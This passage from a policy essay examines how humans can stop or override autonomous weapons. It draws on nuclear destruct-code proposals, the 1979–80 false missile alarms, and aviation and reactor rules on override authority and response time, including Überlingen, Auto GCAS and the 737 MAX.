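An enemy might try to guess the code. Frankel proposed a string of 32 ones and zeros, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. If the receiver allows only *n* attempts and there are *N* possible codes, the chance of a correct guess is *n*/*N*, or about one in 43 million for 100 attempts.

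Theft of the code is a more serious danger. Frankel proposed changing the codes regularly and encrypting each new one with a random key held only at the missile field and the control centre. Codes could also be split between sites, so that a spy at one site would learn nothing useful. Frankel admitted that these measures would not eliminate the risk, and quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who said a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

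To protect against a stolen destruct code, a second code would permanently switch off the missile's destruct receiver. Commanders would send this "disable code" after making a deliberate and irrevocable decision to attack. If an enemy stole the disable code and used it, the missile would be impossible to stop, as missiles are today.

This is a clever solution for unauthorised launches, but it works less well for an authorised launch that turns out to be a mistake, because the disable code removes the power to correct it. Frankel saw this and would have left the receiver on after a launch ordered on warning of an attack, giving leaders about 20 extra minutes to find out whether the warning was real. But if the attack was real, the enemy would have the same 20 minutes to use a stolen code, so in that situation the design reduces the original risk without removing it.

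Frankel thought the extra time might even strengthen deterrence, because an enemy would be more likely to believe that the United States would launch before the first warheads landed. One worry is that a president who believes a launch is reversible may order one too readily. Frankel considered that unrealistic given the previous 40 years, but no leader in that period had a missile that could be called off, so the record offers little reassurance.

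Retired submarine commanders disliked the idea of a destruct signal because it added complexity and another way for the weapon to fail. When pressed, they showed some preference for it over coded locks, which would have kept them from firing at all. Frankel therefore suggested that a destruct signal might serve the same purpose on naval weapons without coded locks, without provoking the emotions that may have kept the locks off.

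### What the screens showed in 1979 and 1980

A power to abort would matter most if leaders launched on a false warning, and American computers produced several. On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD), Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) explains that test software simulating an attack had somehow transferred its data to the live display. Congress's watchdog, the GAO, also concluded that test data had entered the operational system.

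Officers checked the display against the satellites and radars, which had detected no launch. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD recognised and corrected the error in three minutes.

The next serious alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), reconstructs the events. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Duty officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines anyway. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles on their way. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's screen showed an attack from submarines.

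Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. The sensors that fed the posts directly showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

A 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message showing zero attacking missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. On June 6 engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and at 3:38 p.m. it produced another false attack. Crews started their engines again, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officials contained this alarm at a lower level and that the president's airborne command post did not move.

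The most famous story from these alarms is the least certain. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the episode to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dated it to June 3, 1980. An online post, *On June 3, 1980, warning*, reports that the aide's notes, published in 2020, cast doubt on whether the call took place.

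### How close the alarms came

Hart and Goldwater said the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machines' errors. Their figures support this. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the next level, which brings in more senior officers, and none reached the last, which brings in the president.

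In 1985 the GAO gave a congressional committee a more worrying assessment, saying that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true if "reactions" includes bombers preparing to take off. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same faults could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

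The Soviet case depended more on one person. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported a few incoming American missiles and rated the information highly reliable. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, declined to report an attack. He reasoned that a real American strike would involve a huge number of missiles, according to Kania's *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018). He later recalled deciding within about five minutes. Kania calls the decision partly a guess and thinks an officer who trusted the system might well have passed the warning on.

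People found the mistake behind each of these alarms before anyone launched, so none of them shows that an abort would have been needed. They do show that a convincing warning can be disproved within minutes. If a president had launched missiles in response to a warning that took 20 minutes to disprove, they might still have been in the air when people discovered the mistake, and nobody could have stopped them.

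The early check in the American cases seems to have worked because officers had an independent source of information and the first precautions, such as starting engines, were reversible. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that under most conditions NORAD's data had to be compared with the direct sensor feeds before bomber crews went on alert. An army could apply the same rule to drones by requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm a target before launch, since a second feed from the same camera would add no independent information.

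### What governments promise about AI

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains the clearest American commitment on nuclear weapons and AI. As quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. For a decision to end nuclear use, that commitment can only cover further launches and weapons that can still be recalled.

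The word "informing" is important because Dumbacher thinks the main danger from AI is that it gives wrong information to the people who decide. A rule that reserves only the final decision for a human would not address that danger, since a president can follow every procedure and still act on a machine's false report.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with it. On November 19, 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The part of their statement quoted in that paper doesn't mention AI.

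In Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated a policy, weaker than a prohibition, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would go further and ban the use of autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. If it became law unchanged, a human would have to decide to launch, but AI could still choose the target.

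The magazine Providence criticizes Pentagon officials for often assuring audiences that a human will always be "in the loop", when the department has made that commitment only for nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to use nuclear command as a model for drones would have to promise much more than the United States has.

### What the approval covers

When a president approves a strike on a missile silo, the approval covers that silo. Planners have studied it, and the crew loads its location before launch. The missile may miss or fail, but it won't search for a different silo. A commander who sends a drone to attack mobile rocket launchers in a valley approves a much less definite target. If the valley contains six launchers and 30 lorries of a similar shape, the drone might strike any of those 36 objects, and the commander may not have looked at any of them.

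Homing missiles fall in between. Providence gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that, like the Harpoon, does the last part of the search with its own radar. The pilot has still approved an attack on one particular aircraft.

A drone that chooses among many objects is better compared with the nuclear orders that presidents once gave in advance. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower began authorising some commanders to use nuclear weapons after a major attack if they had no time or means to reach the president. Standing orders codenamed "Furtherance" went further. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked. President Johnson changed these orders in October 1968 on the unanimous recommendation of his advisers. Later governments kept narrowing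 such advance permissions, and the last formal one apparently ended in 1992.

Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better communications also made the permissions easier to give up. The United States, which has controlled nuclear weapons for longer than any other country, moved away from broad permission in advance but kept specific approval immediately before launch. Even under the old orders, a human commander usually had to judge whether the conditions had been met, whereas in an autonomous weapon, sensors and software determine this for each target.

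The Soviet Union moved the other way in the 1980s with its Perimeter system. If nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. Blair was uneasy that so few people held this power amid so much automation. But according to the National Security Archive, Perimeter still left the last step to people.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly argue that a government might accept broader permissions for drones, because a mistaken drone strike usually kills far fewer people than a mistaken nuclear launch, which could kill millions. But armies use drones every day, so the deaths from mistaken strikes add up. The lower stakes also weaken the case against an abort command. An enemy that steals the stop code for a batch of drones may defeat one attack, but the theft doesn't leave a country open to nuclear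 attack. Militaries would still have to manage the risk of hijacking, but Strategic Air Command's reason for refusing a destruct command doesn't automatically apply to drones.

The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* uses the 1983 alarm to argue that commanders need a way to intervene in an autonomous weapon's decisions. The example doesn't quite fit, because Petrov stopped a false report before anyone had launched anything. It supports independent human judgement before an attack at least as well as it supports the ability to abort one in progress. The article also proposes punishing people whose intervention was unjustified and made things worse. It exempts those who had good grounds, but the possibility of punishment may make an operator who already hesitates to contradict the machine hesitate longer.

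Armies could learn more from how bombers are controlled than from how missiles are. A first approval would send a drone to a holding area. It would begin selecting targets only after someone had checked the latest information about the target area and sent a second, coded order. Without that order, the drone would turn back. An enemy could therefore prevent the attack by jamming the signal, which makes the method a poor choice for urgent defence. That risk may be acceptable for an attack that can wait until the next day.

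## Who may intervene, and who prevails when person and machine disagree

The second order in that scheme could come from the crew that launched the drone, the person now steering it, a general in a distant headquarters or a patrol that can see the target. Regulators of aircraft and reactors have had to settle similar questions. They usually give one person final authority and limit what that person may do, but in a few situations they give priority to a machine.

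### The captain and the autopilot

Section 91.3 of the aviation rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in the same part of the regulations, but only as far as the emergency requires. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then demand a written report.

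Another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives an airline captain authority "without limitation" over the rest of the crew, even when they do jobs the captain isn't certified to do. But at American scheduled airlines, the captain can't start a flight alone. A dispatcher, who plans and follows the flight from the ground, must also sign its release, and both must believe the flight is safe. Either one can usually stop the flight later. If the captain or the dispatcher concludes that the aircraft can't complete the flight safely, the captain must not continue towards the destination unless the captain sees no safer option.

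The captain's authority over the autopilot depends on being able to disconnect it. Section 25.1329 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Flight guidance system*, requires that each pilot be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly using a control on the control wheel, and the automatic throttle using a control on the thrust levers. In normal conditions, disconnecting them must disturb the flight path only slightly. Even in rare conditions, recovering must not require exceptional skill or strength. When the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a visual and audible warning unlike any other in the cockpit, so that neither assumes the autopilot is still flying the aircraft. Designers must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disconnect.

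A startled pilot may grab the controls without pressing the button to disconnect the autopilot. The FAA requires that the autopilot not create a potential hazard when this happens. A 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, shows the danger. The first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed forward to keep descending, while the autopilot moved part of the tail to raise the nose. When they disconnected it and tried to climb away, the tail was so far out of position that the aircraft pitched up steeply and stalled, and 264 people died. FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) introduced the present rule to address "vulnerabilities" in such equipment, but the rule covers only new designs and significant changes to existing ones.

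### Limits that hold and limits that yield

Even with the autopilot off, a computer may restrict what the pilot can do. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers on a fly-by-wire Airbus prevent the pilot from stalling the wings, banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding about 2.5 times the force of gravity, however hard the pilot moves the stick. Certain faults remove these limits. On the Boeing 777, by contrast, the controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall or banks beyond 35 degrees, but the pilot can overcome the resistance with enough force.

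Aviation Today's *Commercial, Unmanned* (2002) discusses a report on preventing pilots from overriding a computer's restrictions. According to the report, preventing overrides would be harder on Boeing aircraft, and manufacturers design the primary controls "specifically to assure that the pilot never loses control".

The argument for Airbus's approach is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about a stall. Boeing's approach leaves room for emergencies that the designers didn't foresee. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet before its crew pulled out at roughly five times the force of gravity, twice the Airbus limit. The manoeuvre bent the wings, but the aircraft landed safely. But Airbus's limits might well have prevented the fall, which began when the crew let the aircraft roll out of control.

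A hard limit also depends on accurate sensors. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice off Western Australia because its computers accepted false data about the angle at which the wings were meeting the air. The autopilot was already off, and when the captain pulled back on the stick, nothing seemed to happen at first. More than 100 people were injured. Boeing's aircraft can have this kind of fault too, as the 737 MAX later showed.

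For weapons, a limit that the operator can override with deliberate effort suits some boundaries better than others. An operator might need to move a search area by a kilometre because the enemy has moved, and requiring a separate confirmation would make it hard to do this by accident. The border of a hospital's grounds should be a hard limit, at least for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

### Breaking the rules of a reactor licence

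A nuclear reactor's licence and technical specifications set out how its staff must run it. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), the company may depart from them in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and there is no immediately apparent permitted action that would protect people equally well. Paragraph (y) requires that a licensed senior operator, at minimum, approve the departure.

That operator is the lowest-ranking person who can approve the departure. *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. Those staff need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. An industry template had required both the emergency director and a senior operator to agree, and the NRC left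 plants free to keep that practice. Requiring both to agree seems safer when there is time for a short conversation, because otherwise a manager could overrule the person who best understands what the reactor is doing.

The NRC's rules for newer types of reactor, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, keep the emergency power and require approval before the action. They also cover reactors whose output follows demand from the electricity grid. A plant may operate this way only if an operator, an automated control system or a protection system with extra-cautious settings can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safety.

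### The collision over Überlingen

A fatal midair collision showed aviation the danger of not settling whether a person or a machine takes precedence. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both planes and a late arrival at a nearby airport from two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and called Zurich but couldn't get through.

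Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). About once a second, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be too close. If two equipped aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate by data link so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing descended. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about either advisory, repeated the instruction and then told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The Boeing's crew reported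 their TCAS descent 13 seconds before impact, but the controller didn't hear it. The aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev, most of them children, and both pilots of the Boeing. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller.

German investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had flown against the TCAS advisory, but also that the international rules on conflicts between TCAS and controllers were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described TCAS as an additional aid and put more weight on following controllers' instructions. The investigators also faulted the Swiss air traffic company for tolerating a single controller on duty at night. Two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict 17 months earlier, but the rules had not changed.

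In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, made explicit that pilots must follow an advisory from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if a controller instructs them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. When the aircraft leaves its assigned path, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from the other aircraft involved. That responsibility normally resumes when the crew reports that the aircraft has returned to its assigned path. Automated warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS.

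The rule gives TCAS priority over the air traffic controller, but on most aircraft the pilot must still fly the manoeuvre. It also works best if both crews obey. At Überlingen, TCAS kept advising the Boeing to descend while the Tupolev was also descending. Engineers later improved the software so that it could reverse an advisory more reliably when the other aircraft does the opposite of what it should.

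### A fighter that takes the controls

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, moves the controls itself. As *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes it, the system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain and compares its projected path with the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

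Fighters already had ground warnings, but a Pentagon safety study found that these hadn't reduced the rate of crashes into the ground. Pilots turned off systems that gave too many false warnings, and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond to a true one. An automatic pull-up could save an unconscious pilot, but pilots would hate it if it interrupted safe low flying.

Engineers therefore had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. After each run, the pilots rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had acted earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier attempts had measured the limit as a height above the ground, but the engineers found that time worked better. Pilots would accept a hard pull-up if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still clear the ground. An alert pilot would nearly always have acted by then,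 so a pilot who hasn't is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else.

The test team at first let pilots override the system completely. According to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the team changed its mind after tests showed that a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The engineers locked out the pilot's roll and yaw controls during the manoeuvre, but left the pilot able to pull up harder, within limits. The pilot can still cancel the whole manoeuvre by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing with 19 pounds of force. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the pilot's ability to intervene as part of the principle that such a system should do no harm.

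The system has been in service since 2014 and, by the latest count, has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave those figures when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). They may be out of date, because an older Lockheed Martin page, *Auto GCAS*, gives the same figures. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the total. In one of the F-16 rescues, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, came round during the automatic recovery and pulled up harder.

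These results are impressive for a system that acts so rarely, though a full assessment would also count needless pull-ups and any harm they caused. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in crashes of this type, but the laboratory helped to develop the system. People who worked on it seem comfortable with the division of authority. When Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers how much automation they would accept, 80 per cent chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human. So did 65 per cent of the test pilots in a companion study.

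### Why the machine sometimes comes first

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) includes "defer to people" among its 14 principles for designers. This is good general advice, but the aviation cases suggest a more precise rule, that priority should go to the person or machine with the better information and the faster response at that moment. TCAS measures the gap between two aircraft far more often than a controller's radar does, and its instructions reach the pilots without a radio call. Auto GCAS calculates the last moment at which the aircraft can pull up, when the pilot may be unconscious. For most of a flight, though, the captain has much more information than any of these systems about the weather, the passengers and the state of the aircraft.

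The reactor rule fits this pattern less well, because authority passes to the most senior person available, who may know less about the plant than the operator. Rank can reasonably count for more when there is time to consult. It also helps to have someone in charge who can weigh the emergency against everything else happening.

Machines have priority over people only for a narrow task and a short time. Everyone involved also agrees on the task, since neither the pilots nor the controller want a collision, and the aircraft is still flying safely afterwards. A weapon that continued an attack after a person tried to stop it would meet none of these conditions. Deciding whether a truck is a lawful target requires judgement, not just a measurement such as distance to the ground, and people cannot take back control once the warhead has exploded.

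A machine that stops a weapon is much closer to Auto GCAS. Naval guns have long had cut-outs that prevent them from firing when they point at their own ship. A drone could similarly block an attack outside its approved area or near a friendly unit's beacon, without waiting for an operator to notice the mistake.

### Four people who could stop a weapon

With weapons, the people who might want to intervene are often in different places and know different things.

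| Who | What they may know best | Main weakness | Suitable power after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching crew | The weapon's condition and the limits on its mission | May be out of range, or busy with the next launch | Steer it until handover; stop it at any time |
| Remote controller | The weapon's position and what its camera shows | Sees little beyond the camera's view | Steer it, choose targets within the limits, stop it |
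| Higher commander | Ceasefires, new intelligence and the positions of other units | Slow to respond, and seldom sees the target | Change the limits or stop it |
| Forces near the target | The people and vehicles around the target | May have no link to the weapon, and the enemy may capture their radios | Stop it, but not redirect or restart it |

No one in the table is best informed in every case. The remote controller would probably be the first to notice that the camera had locked on to the wrong vehicle. But if a ceasefire began while the drone was in the air, the higher commander might be the only one who knew. Forces near the target might see children in a building that looks empty from above.

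When pilots hand over the controls, they avoid confusion by announcing aloud who is taking them and waiting for the other to confirm. A weapon's software could work the same way. If a ship's crew launches a drone and hands it to a team ashore, the ship would keep authority until the team accepts it. The mission's original limits should stay in force after the handover. The new controller could narrow them, but only the commander who approved the attack should be able to widen them. Otherwise, a handover could easily be used to avoid getting that commander's approval.

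Only one party at a time should be able to steer the weapon or choose its targets. The Nagoya crash shows the danger of having two controllers that each operate part of the machine. But more than one party can have the power to stop the weapon. On American military firing ranges, anyone who sees something unsafe can call a cease-fire, though not everyone can order firing to resume. When aircraft attack close to friendly troops, a trained controller, often on the ground nearby, normally clears each attack and can also call it off. American nuclear command is the opposite extreme, since one person can order a launch and nobody has a formal veto.

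Giving more people the power to stop a weapon prevents more mistaken attacks but also blocks more correct ones. If four people could each stop the weapon, and each independently stopped half of all mistaken attacks and 5 per cent of correct ones, together they would stop about 94 per cent of the mistaken attacks (1 − 0.5⁴) and about 19 per cent of the correct ones (1 − 0.95⁴). In practice they would often rely on the same pictures, so adding people would change both figures less. The power to stop should still be widest for attacks that a force can repeat later. For a ship's defence against incoming missiles, it should probably stay with the crew at the console.

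### When the commands conflict

Suppose a drone is 40 seconds from a building when a patrol nearby sees children inside and sends an abort. Five seconds later, headquarters, which hasn't heard from the patrol, sends a routine order to continue. The drone attacks whether its software follows the latest command or the highest rank. Following rank would repeat the mistake made at Überlingen by preferring the authority with worse information.

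A better default is for a stop command to override any command to continue, unless stopping would make the weapon fall on people. A drone that can circle should do that first, so that a mistaken stop delays the attack by only a few minutes. The attack could resume once the commander had heard the patrol's reason for the stop and issued a new approval. The software should not accept an ordinary "continue" command instead.

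This default would give an enemy a good reason to imitate the patrol. The weapon should therefore accept an abort only with a valid code, just as Slavkovik and colleagues would require users to prove their authority before overriding a machine's refusal. Codes that expire after one mission would limit the damage if the enemy captured a radio. A patrol without a code could still ask the remote controller to send the abort, but that would take longer.

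The commander should write the order of priority into the approval for the attack and have everyone practise it, because there will be no time to argue about it later. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the advisory to climb and the collision, and spent some of them discussing which instruction to follow.

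## How much time a person needs and how much a weapon leaves

The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds, which would be ample for some overrides and far too short for others. When American regulators assess an autopilot failure, they assume that the pilot takes a few seconds to respond. They review a manual action at a nuclear reactor more closely if staff have less than half an hour to spare. The figures differ so much mainly because a pilot has the controls within reach, while a reactor operator may have to work out which of many systems has failed and then send a colleague across the plant to close a valve.

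Both regulators apply the rule that the time available must exceed the time required, with a margin for things going worse than planned:

margin = time available − (time to notice + understand + decide + send the command + have it take effect)

NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) is a guide to judging what reactor staff can do by hand during a fire. It also counts the time staff need to fetch equipment, walk to the right place and check that the action has worked. Weapons designers could easily forget that check. If an operator sends an abort and the screen doesn't confirm it, the operator has to wait without knowing whether it worked, and perhaps send it again.

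The guide distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. One successful abort on a test range would therefore show that aborting is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

### Seconds in the cockpit

Under the American rule on autopilots, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, a malfunction must not cause a hazardous change in the flight path, assuming the pilot starts to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which explains how manufacturers can comply, gives figures for that period.

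Test pilots introduce a fault under the most critical conditions, such as the worst combination of weight, speed and altitude. They then wait until a pilot flying without a view outside could be expected to recognise the need to act. For a sudden fault, this should normally be at least one second, and a manufacturer that claims less has to justify it. After that, the test pilots wait again before they start to recover:

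| Phase of flight | Further delay after recognition |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring flight and approach | 1 second |
| Last part of the landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

In cruise, at least four seconds pass between a sudden fault and the pilot's first correction, and an airliner covers about a kilometre in that time. The design is acceptable if the pilot can then return to normal flight without a dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force on the controls.

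Manufacturers should check that pilots flying near the ground can intervene adequately in any failure likely to happen more than once in ten million flight hours. They should check the same for rarer failures that would be hazardous or catastrophic if the pilot did nothing.

A slow drift off course is harder to catch, and the FAA accepts that a sideways drift in cruise may go unnoticed for a significant time unless the aircraft has an alarm for excessive bank. The short delays are also for a trained pilot with one fairly simple job, which is to take over and level the aircraft. Judging whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees is harder, so the FAA's figures are better treated as a minimum for weapons than as an estimate.

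### Half an hour at a reactor

The current edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard for reactor operators, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time limits on manual actions. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, an earlier edition specified minimum intervals that a plant's design had to provide before it could rely on an operator to act. If a design couldn't provide them, engineers had to automate the action or change the design.

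These intervals were deliberately cautious. According to the 1994 edition, operators should be able to act correctly in less time. But the intervals had been validated with analogue controls, and the NRC later warned that they might not be accurate for other control rooms.

The NRC's fire guide deals with a different problem: drills are easier than real emergencies. Organisers can't safely fill a corridor with smoke, and they may not anticipate obstacles such as a locked door or a stiff valve wheel. In 2004 a panel of six experts therefore estimated how much longer several imaginary drills would have taken in a real fire. In one drill, two operators in separate rooms worked by radio with the control room to protect a cooling system and finished in 24 minutes. The experts' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. In a harder version, where the fire had already closed three valves,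 the drill took 32 minutes and the estimates ranged from 43 to 60.

The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the time measured in a drill. It also warned plants against choosing their most recently trained crew for the drill and letting it prepare. The factor of two is an illustration and not a requirement, because the NRC later abandoned the regulation it had convened the panel to help write. It is still a sensible starting point for weapons, because the panel thought through the delays one by one.

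NRC (2014) issued separate guidance, known as Appendix 18-A, on manual actions that serve as a backup when digital protection systems fail. NRC (2016) replaced it with a version that covers any manual action important to a plant's safety. It has four stages:

1. Analysts calculate the time available from the way the reactor would behave. They estimate the time required by adding up small tasks, such as acknowledging an alarm or choosing a procedure, and may count only on alarms and displays that would still work during the event.
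2. A separate team checks the estimate, for example by walking through the steps at a mock-up of the controls.
3. The crews who would do the job perform it in real time on a simulator of their own plant. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available.
4. The plant keeps monitoring the crews' performance for as long as it relies on the action.

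At an existing plant, every crew takes part in the third stage. If the crews fail, the plant must change its approach, and if no manual method works, it should consider automation.

The margin can be set at the longest time an operator would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. For a weapon, that mistake might be selecting the wrong drone on a crowded screen and having to go back. An abort that works only if nobody makes a mistake would not meet this standard.

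The 30-minute mark applies to the margin, not to the time available. If the margin is less than about 30 minutes, NRC staff review the action more closely, and the plant should validate its estimate by at least two methods. An action with a smaller margin can still pass. A longer margin does not exempt an action from review, because the NRC has set no time beyond which it stops asking for evidence. If weapons reviewers adopted the same mark, nearly every abort would get the closer review.

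### Ten seconds in a car

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane and their distance from other vehicles without the driver's help. When such a car asks the driver to take over, it keeps driving and normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it slows down and stops with its hazard lights on. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, it covers about 360 metres in that time.

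This is longer than the delay in the autopilot tests, which makes sense because the driver may have stopped paying attention to the road. The regulation also requires the car to brake or steer by itself if a collision is imminent, and allows it to begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre without waiting if there is a severe failure.

The default action after the ten seconds matters as much as their length. If the driver has fallen asleep, the car stops. A weapon could likewise abandon an attack unless the operator confirms it. If it instead attacks unless the operator objects, an inattentive operator has the same effect as a consenting one.

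### The 737 MAX

All these figures are only as accurate as their assumptions about people. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a fault in the 737 MAX were badly wrong, and 346 people died in two crashes.

The aircraft had larger engines than the previous 737, and their new housings tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of the two sensors that measured the angle was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the tail's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

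*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigators, the NTSB, describes how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls and follow a memorised procedure, so it classed the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four levels.

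The NTSB report doesn't define "immediate" in seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

Boeing's simulator tests for the hazard assessment also made the fault easier to recognise than it would be in service. Engineers moved the tail directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop but got none of the other warnings that a false sensor reading would produce.

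Those warnings appeared on a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, when its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake at takeoff, which normally warns of a stall, and kept shaking for the whole flight. The crew also got alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain eventually cut the power to the trim motor with two switches on the centre console. He turned it back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew then adjusted the trim by hand until they landed.

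A different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta on October 29, with the same fault. They countered the first two nose-down movements and extended the flaps, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. They countered nearly all of these movements but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

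Nine days later, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to use the two cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

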